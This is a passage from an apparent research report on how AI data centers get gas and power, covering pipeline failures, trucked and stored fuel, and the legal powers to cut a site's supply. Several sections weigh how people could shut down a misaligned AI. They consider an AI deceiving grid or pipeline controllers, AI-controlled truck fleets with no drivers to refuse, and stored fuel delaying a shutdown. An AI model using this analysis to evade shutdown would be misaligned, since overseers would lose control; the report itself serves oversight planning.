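The next large drop in gas production, during Winter Storm Elliott, was faster and farther east. FERC (2023) reported that output in the 48 contiguous states fell by 16.1 Bcf/d, or 16%, between 21 and 24 December 2022. The worst losses were in Appalachia, where production fell by 23% in the Marcellus shale and 54% in the Utica, according to FERC. Appalachia produces more gas than any other US region. It accounted for 29% of US output in 2022, according to slides from the investigation that Heins reproduces in *FERC-NERC-Regional Entity Joint Inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott*.

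FERC attributed low pipeline pressure during this storm largely to freezing at the wells, along with frozen and broken equipment elsewhere in the gas system. Energy Central's *FERC winter storm report congress needs act* quotes the final report's finding that bad roads again prevented necessary maintenance. Nearly 90,000 MW of generation was out at once, and several grid operators had to cut off customers. Gas-fired generators made up 63% of the failures. Fuel problems caused 24% of all failures, freezing 31%, and mechanical or electrical faults 41%, although the cold may also have caused some of those faults.

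Pressure in the pipelines that supply the New York area fell so low that it threatened service, but the American Gas Association says that utilities kept their customers supplied by using contingency plans. If service had failed, recovery could have taken weeks or months, because once a local gas network loses pressure, technicians have to visit each building to close its supply, then return to restart its appliances safely. A data center with its own lateral avoids this problem, because its crew could restart the turbines soon after the pressure returned, as long as the cold hadn't damaged them.

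U.S. gas production fell to 72% of normal at the worst point of the February 2021 storm and to 84% in December 2022. An individual customer's supply depended less on these national totals than on where its gas came from and what its contract guaranteed. A data center in Texas could have run out of gas in February 2021 while one in Ohio had plenty, and the reverse might have happened in December 2022.

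### How often gas customers run short

The gas industry describes such failures as rare. The Natural Gas Council, a group of trade associations, told the Energy Department that how gas behaves and how companies move it make disruptions unlikely and limit their severity. The American Gas Association's *Americans Depend On Natural Gas Infrastructure* says that the average American household loses electricity at least once a year, while only one household in a thousand has an unplanned gas outage.

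By contrast, gas power stations ran short of fuel about a thousand times a year between January 2012 and April 2016, and one in five ran short at least once in that period (Freeman 2018). The researchers took these figures from failure reports that power stations had filed with NERC, because pipeline outage data were almost impossible to obtain. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Natural Gas Grid Needs Better Monitoring* notes that NERC called in 2013 for a central record of pipeline outages, and that no one had acted on this in the following years.

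The figures for households and power stations can both be true, because gas companies treat the two differently. Homes have firm service and come first in a shortage. Many power stations buy cheaper interruptible service, and some of Freeman's thousand events a year may have been interruptions that their contracts allowed. Judson cites a reliability of more than 99.999% for firm contracts, or at most about five minutes a year without gas, but the figure seems to come from a pipeline company. A data center that pays for firm service should have a much more reliable supply than a typical gas power station, but probably a less reliable one than a home, because it would rank lower in an emergency.

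Both storms also came after the period that Freeman studied. Public evidence on ordinary failures is therefore poor, though a few famous ones are well documented. A developer who wants to know how often a particular pipeline has failed to deliver may have to rely on what the pipeline company says.

### How many suppliers a site really has

The gas supply is hard to stop nationwide because it has hundreds of thousands of wells and more than 200 pipeline systems. GTI Energy's *Maintaining Reliability of Energy Systems with Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2026) counts over 3 million miles of pipe, most of it in local networks, and more than 500 storage facilities. Judson concluded that the gas network has few single points whose failure could spread through the whole system. In contrast, one fault on the electric grid can overload other lines and cause a cascade, as in August 2003, when much of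 the Northeast lost power.

Fewer companies control the gas network than you would expect from these numbers. Williams and Kinder Morgan each say they move a third or more of the country's gas. A shared software fault or a bad decision at one of these companies could affect several pipelines at once. The managers of two or three companies could cause a serious shortage, though no single company could stop the national supply.

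Often only a few main pipelines bring gas into a region. In 2000, an explosion shut down a pipeline in New Mexico, and the price of gas in California rose from about $4 to $7 per million Btu. California avoided a worse shortage partly because the accident happened in August, when demand was low enough for companies to draw gas from storage and refill it before winter. A region with little storage of its own would have had more trouble, especially in January.

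A site may get all its gas through one lateral, the smaller pipe that branches off a main pipeline. Some developers plan to connect the lateral to two main pipelines, as Williams does at its Socrates project in Ohio. This protects the site if one of the main pipelines fails, but not if the lateral fails.

| Level | Gas supply | Grid electricity |
|---|---|---|
| One data center | Often one lateral, from one or two main pipelines | Usually at least two high-voltage lines into a substation |
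| One region | A few main pipelines, plus any local wells and storage | Hundreds of power stations that use several fuels, often under one grid operator |
| The country | Hundreds of thousands of wells and more than 200 pipeline systems | More than 10,000 power stations, on three large grids that are mostly separate |

The grid entries are typical values, and actual connections vary a good deal. A grid substation can also be a single point of failure, since a fire or flood there could cut off a data center just as a broken lateral would.

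### Many power stations, few grid operators

The grid's main advantage over a gas pipeline is the variety of its fuels, although cold weather can stop other kinds of power plant too. In February 2021, 27% of the generators that failed were wind farms, many of them with ice on the blades. The grid is also losing some of that variety. In *Interconnected Bulk Energy System*, Robb and Lauby, NERC's chief executive and chief engineer, argue that gas and electricity now form one interconnected system because gas has become the dominant fuel for power as coal and nuclear plants retire.

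Control over the grid is much more concentrated than its power stations are. Seven regional operators, including ERCOT and PJM, manage the supply for about two thirds of US electricity customers, and several dozen utilities and public agencies balance the rest. They have to be able to give orders quickly to keep the grid in balance. ERCOT's control room ordered 20,000 MW of customer demand off the grid in less than 18 hours. That is about four times the power of all the on-site gas plants that Cleanview now counts at US data centers. Utilities, not ERCOT, operate the switches, and they carried out its orders.

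Gas has no equivalent of ERCOT. Each company runs its own pipelines, and its controllers can ask another company's controllers for help but can't give them orders. Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, pointed out in 2023 that no federal agency was responsible for the reliability of gas supply, according to S&P Global. He called this a gap that somebody should fill, though not necessarily FERC.

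This affects how people could stop a misaligned AI running at several data centers. If the sites bought their power from one regional grid, a single control room could arrange to cut them all off, probably within minutes if the utilities could switch the sites off separately. If the sites had their own turbines, someone would have to persuade the pipeline company or the plant staff for each site, which would take longer, and one refusal would leave a site running. But an AI that deceived the staff of one gas control room could protect only the sites on that company's pipelines, while deceiving a regional grid operator might protect every grid-connected site in several states.

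### Why a strong network can leave one site exposed

The national gas network is reliable because when one part fails, others can replace it. The closer a failure is to a single site, the fewer alternatives that site has. Cold weather can also make those alternatives unavailable when the site needs them, because it disrupts many wells at once and raises other customers' demand.

Suppose that either of two main pipelines could supply a site alone, and that each is unable to do so 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out together only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each pipeline's failures come from something that stops both at once, such as a deep freeze. The site then has no gas for:

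0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11% of the time

With two pipelines, the gas supply would be out for about nine and a half hours a year. A third or fourth pipeline would barely reduce this if the same freeze stopped them all. If the gas from both pipelines also has to pass through one lateral, and the lateral is out of service 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about 0.21% of the time, or 18 hours a year. That is about twice the downtime that a customer who wants power 99.9% of the time can accept, even if the turbines never break down.

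The percentages are illustrative because nobody publishes the real ones, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Adding suppliers reduces a site's outages until the lateral and the shared risks account for nearly all of them. After that, the owner can reduce outages further only by building a second lateral, choosing pipelines that draw on different producing regions, or keeping fuel on site.

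A second lateral from a separate pipeline would remove almost all of the lateral's 0.1%, because both would rarely be out of service at once. Anyone trying to stop the site from outside would also have to close two valves, possibly run by two companies.

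## Trucked gas and fuel stored on site

A site without a second lateral can truck in fuel or store it in tanks in case the pipeline supply stops. At least three American data centers have used trucked gas because their pipelines weren't ready. Either option makes a site less dependent on its pipeline company, but people still have to drive the trucks and refill the tanks.

### How a virtual pipeline works

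The gas industry calls regular deliveries by truck a virtual pipeline. Mines and drilling sites far from any real pipeline have long bought gas this way, usually as compressed natural gas (CNG). A delivery has four steps:

- **Buying the gas.** The supplier takes gas from a main pipeline at a filling station. This needs the same wells, controllers and schedulers as any other pipeline delivery.
- **Compression.** The station dries the gas and raises it to around 3,600 psi, at least twice the pressure in a main pipeline. Operators fill the trailers, which hold racks of long cylinders, and mechanics maintain the compressors.
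- **Driving.** Drivers take the trailers to the site, sometimes for several hours each way. Dispatchers plan the trips, and workshops service the trucks and inspect the cylinders.
- **Unloading.** At the site, a technician connects a hose to equipment that warms the gas and lowers its pressure to suit the generators. The driver leaves the full trailer there and takes an empty one back.

A plant makes liquefied natural gas (LNG) by cooling gas to about −260 degrees Fahrenheit, which shrinks it to a six-hundredth of its normal volume. An LNG tanker carries two or three times as much energy as a trailer of compressed natural gas, but the site has to warm the liquid back into gas. Liquefaction plants are also more complicated than the stations that fill compressed-gas trailers, and there are fewer of them, so the nearest one may be far away.

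One company often handles most of the work of supplying trucked gas. Certarus, a Canadian supplier, is delivering enough gas to generate 50 MW for a data center developer it hasn't named. Its service includes compression, logistics, mobile storage, unloading and monitoring, according to The Crude Life's *Certarus to Deliver 50 MW Off-Grid Natural Gas Power*. Certarus also uses outside trucking companies, so the drivers may work for someone else.

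### Oracle's trucks

On 8 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was using trucked gas to keep its AI data centers on schedule. According to Stan (2026), who relayed the report in *Oracle moves gas by trucks*, Certarus supplied a site outside Salt Lake City for more than a year while the site waited for a pipeline, and VoltaGrid is supplying early work at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas. That campus will have more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* Enough trucked gas to generate 100 MW would run about 24 of them.

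Oracle is considering the same method for Project Jupiter, whose pipeline is late because New Mexico twice refused it a route across state land. Oracle didn't answer Bloomberg's request for comment, but soon afterward it posted about one of its gas suppliers on social media.

Trucks could replace the missing pipeline there, but they would have no fuel cells to supply until the state grants the power plant an air permit. Work on the plant hadn't begun when Oracle showed journalists around the site in mid-October because the state hadn't issued the permit, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). In November, the plant's owner gave up its right to a decision by the 23rd to avoid risking a refusal, Ashraf reported in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. The state plans a public hearing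 in December.

### How many deliveries a site needs

Ellie Holbrook, an energy analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Bloomberg that one large trailer would run 100 MW of Project Jupiter for about 40 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so that load needs:

1,440 ÷ 40 = 36 deliveries a day

At its full 2.45 GW, the site would need about 880 truckloads of gas a day, or one every 98 seconds. Under the output cap that Oracle proposed in October, it would average about 1.6 GW and need around 580 a day.

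SemiAnalysis had given a higher estimate in July. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported it as about 55 tankers a day for 100 MW, so each would last 26 minutes. The difference probably comes from trailer size. At 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the heat rate in Project Jupiter's draft permit, 100 MW of fuel cells use 15.6 billion Btu a day. With 36 deliveries, each trailer must hold about 433 million Btu, or 420,000 cubic feet of gas. With 55, each must hold 284 million Btu, or 270,000 cubic feet, and CNG trailers come in both sizes.

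A less efficient generator could also explain the gap. If the trailers were the same size in both estimates, 55 deliveries would imply a heat rate of about 9,900 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which might fit a small turbine but not a fuel cell. This explanation seems less likely, because Project Jupiter had already switched to fuel cells by July. ServerNews is probably mistaken in describing the fuel as liquefied gas, because a typical LNG tanker holds about 830 million Btu, so 19 tankers a day would be enough.

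According to ServerNews, SemiAnalysis thought that trucks could supply at most 100–200 MW at Project Jupiter, and that the largest known American project of this kind was designed for 135 MW. At 200 MW, a truck would arrive every 13–20 minutes. Suppliers expect the business to grow. Certarus has ordered about $100 million of gas transport equipment, which Marcellus Drilling News' *No Pipeline?* (2026) links to demand from AI data centers. But trucking in several times as much gas as the 135 MW project needs would still fuel only part of a 1 GW site.

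Logistics probably limits the use of trucked gas more than price does. Jack Weixel of East Daley Analytics, an energy research firm, estimated that trucked gas costs about four times as much as gas at a major pipeline hub, once labor, equipment and truck fuel are included. (His name appears in 聯合新聞網's *甲骨文靠卡車送氣為AI資料中心供電 大摩警告工程延後恐添債務壓力*, a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's report.) If the hub price were $3 per million Btu, trucked gas would cost $12, which would add about six cents to each kilowatt-hour from a fuel cell. The extra cost for 100 MW running all year would be about $51 million. By Thomas's revenue estimate, the same 100 MW could bring in more than $1 billion a year.

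### How many drivers that takes

Suppose the filling station is 100 miles from the site, a round trip takes five hours including stops, and each driver makes two trips per shift, which fits within the federal limit of 11 hours at the wheel. Supplying 100 MW then takes 18–28 shifts a day, or roughly 25–39 drivers who each work five days a week.

If anyone did supply a 1 GW site with trucked gas, it would take 250–385 drivers. The national averages worked out earlier imply about 70 pipeline workers for a site of that size, and most of them would still be needed because trucked gas travels by pipeline as far as the filling station. The site would also need more dispatchers, mechanics and unloading crews.

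The drivers' absence would also matter much sooner. An unattended pipeline might keep up its full flow for about six days, under the earlier assumption about compressor faults, but a site on trucked gas would run only until it emptied the trailers parked there. Twenty large trailers would run 1 GW for about an hour at 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

### Diesel, LNG and batteries

Data centers on the grid usually keep diesel generators for blackouts, with tanks that hold a day or two of fuel. A gallon of diesel contains about 137,000 Btu, so at a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site would burn this much in a day:

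24,000,000 kWh × 9,000 ÷ 137,000 ≈ 1.6 million gallons

That is about 200 tankers of 8,000 gallons each. At the same heat rate, the site would need about 260 LNG tankers or 500–760 CNG trailers, so diesel takes the fewest trucks, but delivering enough of it would still be very hard. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* argues that refueling a 500 MW data center during a long outage is nearly impossible. The company sells gas generators, so it has a reason to criticize diesel, but the arithmetic supports the claim. A 500 MW site would need a tanker about every 15 minutes, probably just after a storm, when hospitals and other data centers would also be ordering diesel.

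Sites with their own gas plants may have no diesel. According to Robin (2026), in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, Project Jupiter will have a small substation for limited emergency backup instead of diesel. If the pipeline failed, the site would have the gas left in its lateral, whatever power the utility could send, and perhaps some batteries.

A dual-fuel turbine can burn either gas or a liquid fuel such as diesel, and many can switch while running. Some power stations on the grid use them to get through cold weeks when gas is scarce. An owner has to buy turbines with the right fuel equipment, build the tanks, and test the system regularly, because one that has sat idle for a year may not work when the gas stops. Air permits often limit how many hours a turbine can run on liquid fuel. Fuel cells can't run on diesel, and neither can ordinary gas engines like those in Shackelford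 County.

Any of these generators can run on LNG once it has turned back into gas. Some gas utilities store LNG in large insulated tanks for the coldest days, and one tank can hold the equivalent of a billion cubic feet of gas. A data center could build a similar tank, but it would need space, safety approval, and either a liquefaction plant or a great many tanker deliveries to fill it.

Developers are also putting batteries beside gas plants for data centers (Chediak and Ma, 2026, *Data centers are finding a surprising way to deploy batteries*), but on a site disconnected from the grid, only the generators can recharge them.

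### How long the stores would last

The table shows how long each store could run a 1 GW site at full load and at 5% load (50 MW). The store sizes are assumptions, chosen to be typical or at least buildable, except for the lateral. That is the 18-mile pipe planned for Project Jupiter, with the 30-bar pressure drop used earlier. The calculations use a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour and assume that nothing refills the store.

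| Store | Assumed size | At full load | At 5% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency batteries beside the servers | 83 MWh | 5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 50 battery containers | 300 MWh | 18 minutes | 6 hours |
| 20 parked CNG trailers | 8.7 billion Btu | about 1 hour | 19 hours |
| Gas in an 18-mile lateral | 9.7 million cubic feet | about 1 hour | 22 hours |
| Large battery plant | 4,000 MWh | 4 hours | 3 days |
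| Diesel tanks for backup generators | 3.2 million gallons | 2 days | 40 days |
| Diesel tanks for dual-fuel turbines | 4.7 million gallons | 3 days | 60 days |
| One large LNG tank | 12 million gallons | 5 days | 3 months |

The 5% figures assume that the site can switch off most of its chips and cooling and run only a few generators, so that those generators stay efficient. The remaining 50 MW would still power a large computer, with 25,000 AI chips if each needs 2 kW including its share of the cooling.

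At that load, the site would probably run out of fuel before it ran out of working generators. It could run one turbine and hold the others in reserve, so a fault that software couldn't clear would disable only one machine out of many. But it would still need working fuel pumps, controls and cooling, any of which could fail before the fuel ran out. Untreated diesel also deteriorates within about a year and can clog filters.

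### What trucks and tanks change

While a site runs on trucked gas, it relies on more people than it would with a pipeline, and it relies on them from hour to hour. Anyone who can close the gate or block the road can interrupt the supply without special knowledge or access to a control room. A driver who refuses to deliver stops only one load, but if most drivers refused, the site would soon have to shut down.

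Trucks make the gas supply harder to interrupt at points farther from the site. A lateral pipeline ties a site to one or two main pipelines, whereas a supplier can fill its trailers at any suitable station within a few hours' drive, so deliveries could continue even if one pipeline company closed its valves. Trucks also make it harder for a government to block supply by refusing permission, because New Mexico could deny a pipeline a route across state land but trucks could still use public roads.

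Trucks are much less useful as protection against bad weather. They carry gas from the same network, so when wells freeze across a region, the filling stations may run short as well. Ice also closes roads, and in February 2021 it blocked the trucks that carried water away from the wells.

Trucks can't replace the pipeline to a 1 GW campus, but they could supply a twentieth of its load. A site that cut its demand to 50 MW would need only 18–28 CNG deliveries a day, which about 13–19 drivers could make. Certarus already supplies that much gas to one customer. The site could keep running at 50 MW for as long as a small group of drivers, mechanics and station operators kept working and the filling stations had gas.

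A site with stored fuel still depends on people, but the fuel can delay the effect of a work stoppage by days or months. Somebody has to fill the tanks, and diesel adds a second group of workers at refineries, fuel terminals and trucking companies. Stored fuel also makes a site harder to stop deliberately. If the turbines can switch to diesel, closing the gas inlet no longer stops them quickly, so people would have to shut down the generators or close both the gas inlet and the tank valves. An islanded site with dual-fuel turbines and full tanks could run at full load for three days after its gas was cut off.

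Self-driving trucks would remove the largest group of workers in a virtual pipeline. Driverless trucks have carried freight on some Texas highways since 2025, but CNG and LNG are hazardous cargoes and would probably come later. The trucks would need little outside fuel, because they can run on natural gas and a 200-mile round trip uses only about 1% of the energy in a large trailer's load. Gazelle Transportation, a trucking company that works with Certarus in California, has converted 36 of its trucks to CNG, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Certarus Plans Bakersfield CNG Hub, Its First Permanent Natural Gas Supply Point* (2026).

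But people would still have to connect hoses, inspect cylinders, change tires and repair compressors, unless robots could do those jobs too. Supplying 1 GW over the distances assumed here would take at least 72,000 miles of driving a day. If each truck needed a service every 25,000 miles, a workshop would have to do about three services a day.

With self-driving trucks, the power to interrupt deliveries would also pass from hundreds of drivers to whoever controlled the fleet's software. A fleet operator could stop every truck with one command, much as Colonial's managers stopped their pipeline. But if an AI controlled that software, there would be no drivers to notice that something was wrong or refuse to make the trip.

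## Who can lawfully block or cut off a site's gas

Most people who could physically stop a data center's gas need a legal reason to do it. A state official can refuse to approve a pipeline's route, and a pipeline company can reduce deliveries in a shortage, but each may act only on grounds set by a law or contract. Legislators wrote most of these laws to deal with land, pollution and fuel shortages, so it isn't clear that any of them would apply to a dangerous AI.

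### Approval of a new pipeline

The Natural Gas Act requires a company to get a certificate from FERC before building an interstate pipeline. To grant one, FERC must find that the public needs the project. Its staff review the environmental effects, opponents file objections, and the commissioners vote. This process often takes a year or more for a large pipeline.

A company that already holds a "blanket certificate", a standing approval for routine work, can use a faster procedure. It notifies FERC of the project, and anyone who objects has 60 days to protest. If nobody does, the company can build. If the company can't resolve a protest within another 30 days, FERC treats the request as an ordinary application.

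FERC's approval also lets the company take land from owners who refuse to sell. One developer used this power in 2026 to sue landowners in Mississippi (Planetizen, *Developers sue Mississippi landowners who object to pipeline through their land*, 2026). In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* that the power extends to state-owned land. States have more power to block a pipeline under the Clean Water Act, because a pipeline that needs a federal permit to cross rivers or wetlands usually also needs the state to certify that it won't harm water quality. New York refused to certify the Constitution Pipeline in 2016, and its developers abandoned the project four years later.

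FERC has no authority over many pipelines that stay within one state. A company that carries Texas gas to a Texas customer needs an operating permit from the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, but the commission doesn't approve the route. Many Texas pipeline companies can also take private land by eminent domain. A developer in Texas can therefore avoid most of the approvals that have delayed Project Jupiter in New Mexico, but still needs an air permit for its generators.

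### The Project Jupiter pipeline

Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, applied in January 2026 to build the 18-mile lateral to Project Jupiter. The whole lateral would lie in one New Mexico county, but it needs FERC's approval because it would take gas from an interstate pipeline. Transwestern used the faster procedure, asked to start construction on 15 April and planned to deliver gas by August.

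Most of the route crosses federal land. The Interior Department authorized 16 miles of it after a 14-day emergency environmental review, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. The review would normally take about a year.

The state owned only 0.63 miles of the route, or about 3.5%. Stephanie Garcia Richard, New Mexico's elected commissioner of public lands, refused to lease it in March. Her office told the company to find a route that avoided state land, and Energy Transfer replied that FERC would determine the final route, according to KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). The company applied again, and she refused again in July on the grounds that the pipeline would benefit the project's investors but not the state's land, according to KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks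 Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026).

The federal review was also running late. On 13 April, the last day for protests, FERC's staff objected because the application lacked a statement from the state's historic preservation office that the work would not affect historic sites. That office received the request for one only the next day, according to KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026). Transwestern and Oracle asked for more time to supply the document and urged FERC to approve the pipeline immediately. In July, FERC scheduled an environmental assessment, which suggests that the project had lost its faster route to approval. In August, Energy Transfer moved the expected start of service from that month to February 2027.

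Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, criticized the assessment in October for leaving out the data center's emissions. KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026) reports that he compared this to reviewing a car's fuel line while ignoring its exhaust. His argument is harder to make because the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal agencies need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one they are approving. Torrez can answer that the lateral and the campus are hardly separate, because the lateral has no other customer and the campus needs its gas.

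By early December, FERC had apparently not decided. It had recently approved five other gas projects, including a 36-mile pipeline in New Mexico and Texas, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects*.

### What the land commissioner could and couldn't stop

Garcia Richard blocked the planned route, at least for a time. How much of the six-month delay she caused is unclear, because the pipeline also needed FERC's approval before it could open. She had no power over the federal land and couldn't stop the company from going around the state's parcel. Work on the data center's buildings continued, and Oracle considered trucking in gas as a temporary substitute.

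If FERC approves the lateral, Transwestern could probably ask a federal court for the strip of state land under the 2021 ruling. It would have to pay for the land, and New Mexico could contest the case. The refusal may end sooner, because Garcia Richard's term ends at the end of the year and her successor could approve a new application.

Even so, the delay led Oracle to send a force majeure notice to the campus's developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl. In such a notice, a company claims that events outside its control may excuse it from a contract. TradingPedia, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the notice could let Oracle suspend some payments if the campus misses its planned opening in 2028. Oracle called the notice a precaution and said the project was still on schedule.

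Energy Transfer also plans a second lateral, the Red Chile, which would branch off its proposed pipeline from Texas to Phoenix and run only 50 feet from the first lateral, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027*. If it serves the same campus, the site would have a second source of gas. But the same company would own both laterals, and a single fire or digging accident could damage both.

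### The state's control over the power plant

New Mexico has more control over the generators than over the pipeline because the generators need an air permit from the state's environment department. In October, after the developers revised the plant's design, the department's lawyers called the application "not ready for primetime". On 3 November the department and the developers jointly asked to cancel the public hearing planned for 7 December, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), and the department couldn't say how long its review would take. Opponents also question Bloom's emissions forecast, which multiplied the result of a test on one 65 kW unit by 37,800, so a small error in the test would become a large one.

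The delay probably moves the decision to a new administration. Deb Haaland, the governor-elect, has said she will pause large data center developments on her first day in office. When the legislature meets on 19 January, members are expected to propose both a moratorium and a permanent ban. Linda Trujillo, the new senate majority leader, told KRWG that she was concerned about a ban and preferred a colleague's bill that would set conditions on water, air quality and wages (*NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation*, 2026).

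Project Jupiter is more exposed to such a pause than the Texas sites that already hold permits. The developers' lawyer said her client would lose $325 million a month if the permit didn't arrive by November, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). Each month's loss would be more than five times the pipeline's $60 million cost. But a loss that large also gives the developers a strong reason to look for a way around any official who refuses them.

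### xAI's turbines ran while their permits were in dispute

Refusing a permit has much less effect if the company is already running the equipment. xAI began using gas turbines at its first Memphis site in 2024, claiming an exemption for equipment that stays on site less than a year. It ran as many as 35, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

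The company did the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center. It put the power plant about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator. In July 2025 that regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary, so they needed no air permit. The company installed at least 27 of them between August and December, totaling at least 495 MW. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, arguing that the Clean Air Act required permits. By October the site had 69 turbines. The state had also let some of them run five months past their one-year limit because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

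In June, the US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, arguing that the data center mattered to national security because the Pentagon uses a version of xAI's Grok model in choosing military targets. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end a suit that private citizens had brought. She wrote that national security concerns weren't relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

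On 30 October, she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction to stop the turbines. A month later, the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). As of early December, no court appears to have ordered xAI to stop the turbines.

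The possible fines are small compared with what the electricity is worth. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* puts the maximum at about €107,000 (roughly $124,000) a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a violation, fines would total about $3.3 million a day. By Thomas's estimate, 495 MW could bring in about $15 million a day. TecnoAndroid reports that the company plans to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, when a permitted permanent plant should replace them. By then, the first turbines could have run for almost two years, possibly without a final ruling.

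Project Jupiter and Southaven differ mainly in what the company needed before it could start. Project Jupiter, in New Mexico, needed a pipeline, and each landowner along a pipeline's route has a chance to refuse, so delay helped the project's opponents. At Southaven, in Mississippi, xAI used trailer-mounted turbines, which can arrive within weeks and earn revenue during a legal dispute, so the company benefited while the dispute continued.

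The government may not want to use its powers to cut off a dangerous AI, though proposals to do so usually assume that it would. In Southaven, the state regulator saw no need for a permit, and the Justice Department defended the company, partly because the military relied on its AI. Only private citizens made a serious attempt to stop the turbines.

### How a pipeline company can reduce deliveries

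Once gas is flowing, the pipeline company has the most direct legal power to stop it. Its tariff, a public set of terms filed with FERC, states when it may do so.

A pipeline company's schedulers can reduce deliveries to a customer with interruptible service if firm customers ask for the space. They can do this at several fixed times during the day, usually with a few hours' notice, and without an emergency or an official's approval. A firm customer normally loses gas only because of repairs, an accident or some other event beyond the company's control. When the pipeline can't meet all its firm orders, the company usually divides the shortage among firm customers in proportion to what each has reserved.

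Companies also issue operational flow orders when pressure is falling or customers are taking more than they ordered. Such an order might require customers to use no more gas than their suppliers have put into the pipe. Customers get a few hours' to about a day's notice, and those who disobey pay a penalty on each extra dekatherm.

A penalty might not stop an AI data center. At the heat rate used earlier, a 1 GW site burns 9,000 dekatherms an hour. If the penalty were $25 per dekatherm, an illustrative but plausible figure, running at full power with no gas of its own would cost:

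9,000 × $25 = $225,000 an hour

At the middle of Thomas's range, the site would earn about $1.26 million in the same hour. The penalty would have to reach about $140 per dekatherm to equal that revenue. To be sure of stopping the site, the company would have to close or restrict the valve at the meter.

In a serious shortage, federal and state priority rules matter more than the contract. They generally put homes, hospitals and other essential users first. On 12 February 2021, as a severe freeze approached, the Texas Railroad Commission issued an emergency order that moved gas deliveries for power stations serving such customers up to second place. It later adopted a permanent rule that ranks power stations just below homes. That rule seems to cover only generators registered with a grid operator, so turbines at a data center that runs off the grid might rank with factories instead.

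Under a 1978 law, the president can declare a natural gas emergency, for up to 120 days at a time, when a severe shortage threatens the supply to homes and other high-priority users. The government can then redirect gas to them. PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety agency, can order a company to shut down a hazardous pipeline. It usually has to hold a hearing first, but it can skip the hearing if waiting would probably cause serious harm.

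A pipeline company that merely distrusted a customer's AI would have no such ground. The Natural Gas Act forbids it to discriminate unfairly between customers, and it generally needs FERC's approval to abandon a service. If it cut off the gas because of a suspicion that proved wrong, the customer could sue for its losses, which might be about $30 million a day for a 1 GW site.

### Electric utilities and the Texas law on large customers

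Electric utilities work under similar limits. They can disconnect a customer that doesn't pay, usually after days or weeks of notice. They can disconnect a customer immediately if its equipment is dangerous or a grid operator orders emergency cuts. Disconnecting a large data center on its own high-voltage line can take one command to a circuit breaker.

Texas went further with SB6, its 2025 law on customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect to the ERCOT grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders emergency blackouts. In a less severe emergency, ERCOT can require large customers to reduce demand or switch to backup generators.

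An islanded site appears to be outside this part of the law because it never asks for a grid connection. It has no utility line for ERCOT to switch off, and nothing in SB6 seems to let ERCOT close a gas valve. A data center with both a grid connection and turbines is only partly covered. ERCOT can cut its grid supply, but the chips can keep running on power from the turbines. In some emergencies ERCOT would want this, since it frees grid power for everyone else.

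SB6 may therefore give people more control over sites that stay on the grid while encouraging others to leave it, as Thomas suspects, which would reduce Texas's ability to cut off those that leave. A law that covered all large data centers, whatever their source of power, would remove the incentive to leave the grid.

### Whether any existing power covers a dangerous AI

The table compares the main legal ways to stop a site's gas or generators. The speeds are rough estimates for a clear case in which nobody resists.

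| Power | Who decides | Grounds | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting interruptible service | Pipeline company | Firm customers need the space | Hours |
| Cutting firm service | Pipeline company | Repairs, accidents or events beyond its control | Minutes to days |
| Flow order | Pipeline company | Falling pressure or customers taking too much gas | Hours to a day |
| Curtailment | Pipeline company, under state or federal rules | Too little gas for everyone | Hours |
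| Federal gas emergency | President | Severe shortage that threatens essential users | Days |
| Pipeline safety order | PHMSA | Danger from the pipeline itself | Hours to days |
| Injunction | Judge | A likely breach of law, such as a missing permit | Days to months |
| Emergency disconnection under a building code | Local building official | Immediate danger to life or property | Minutes to hours |
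| Disaster declaration | State governor | Actual or imminent widespread harm | Hours to days |

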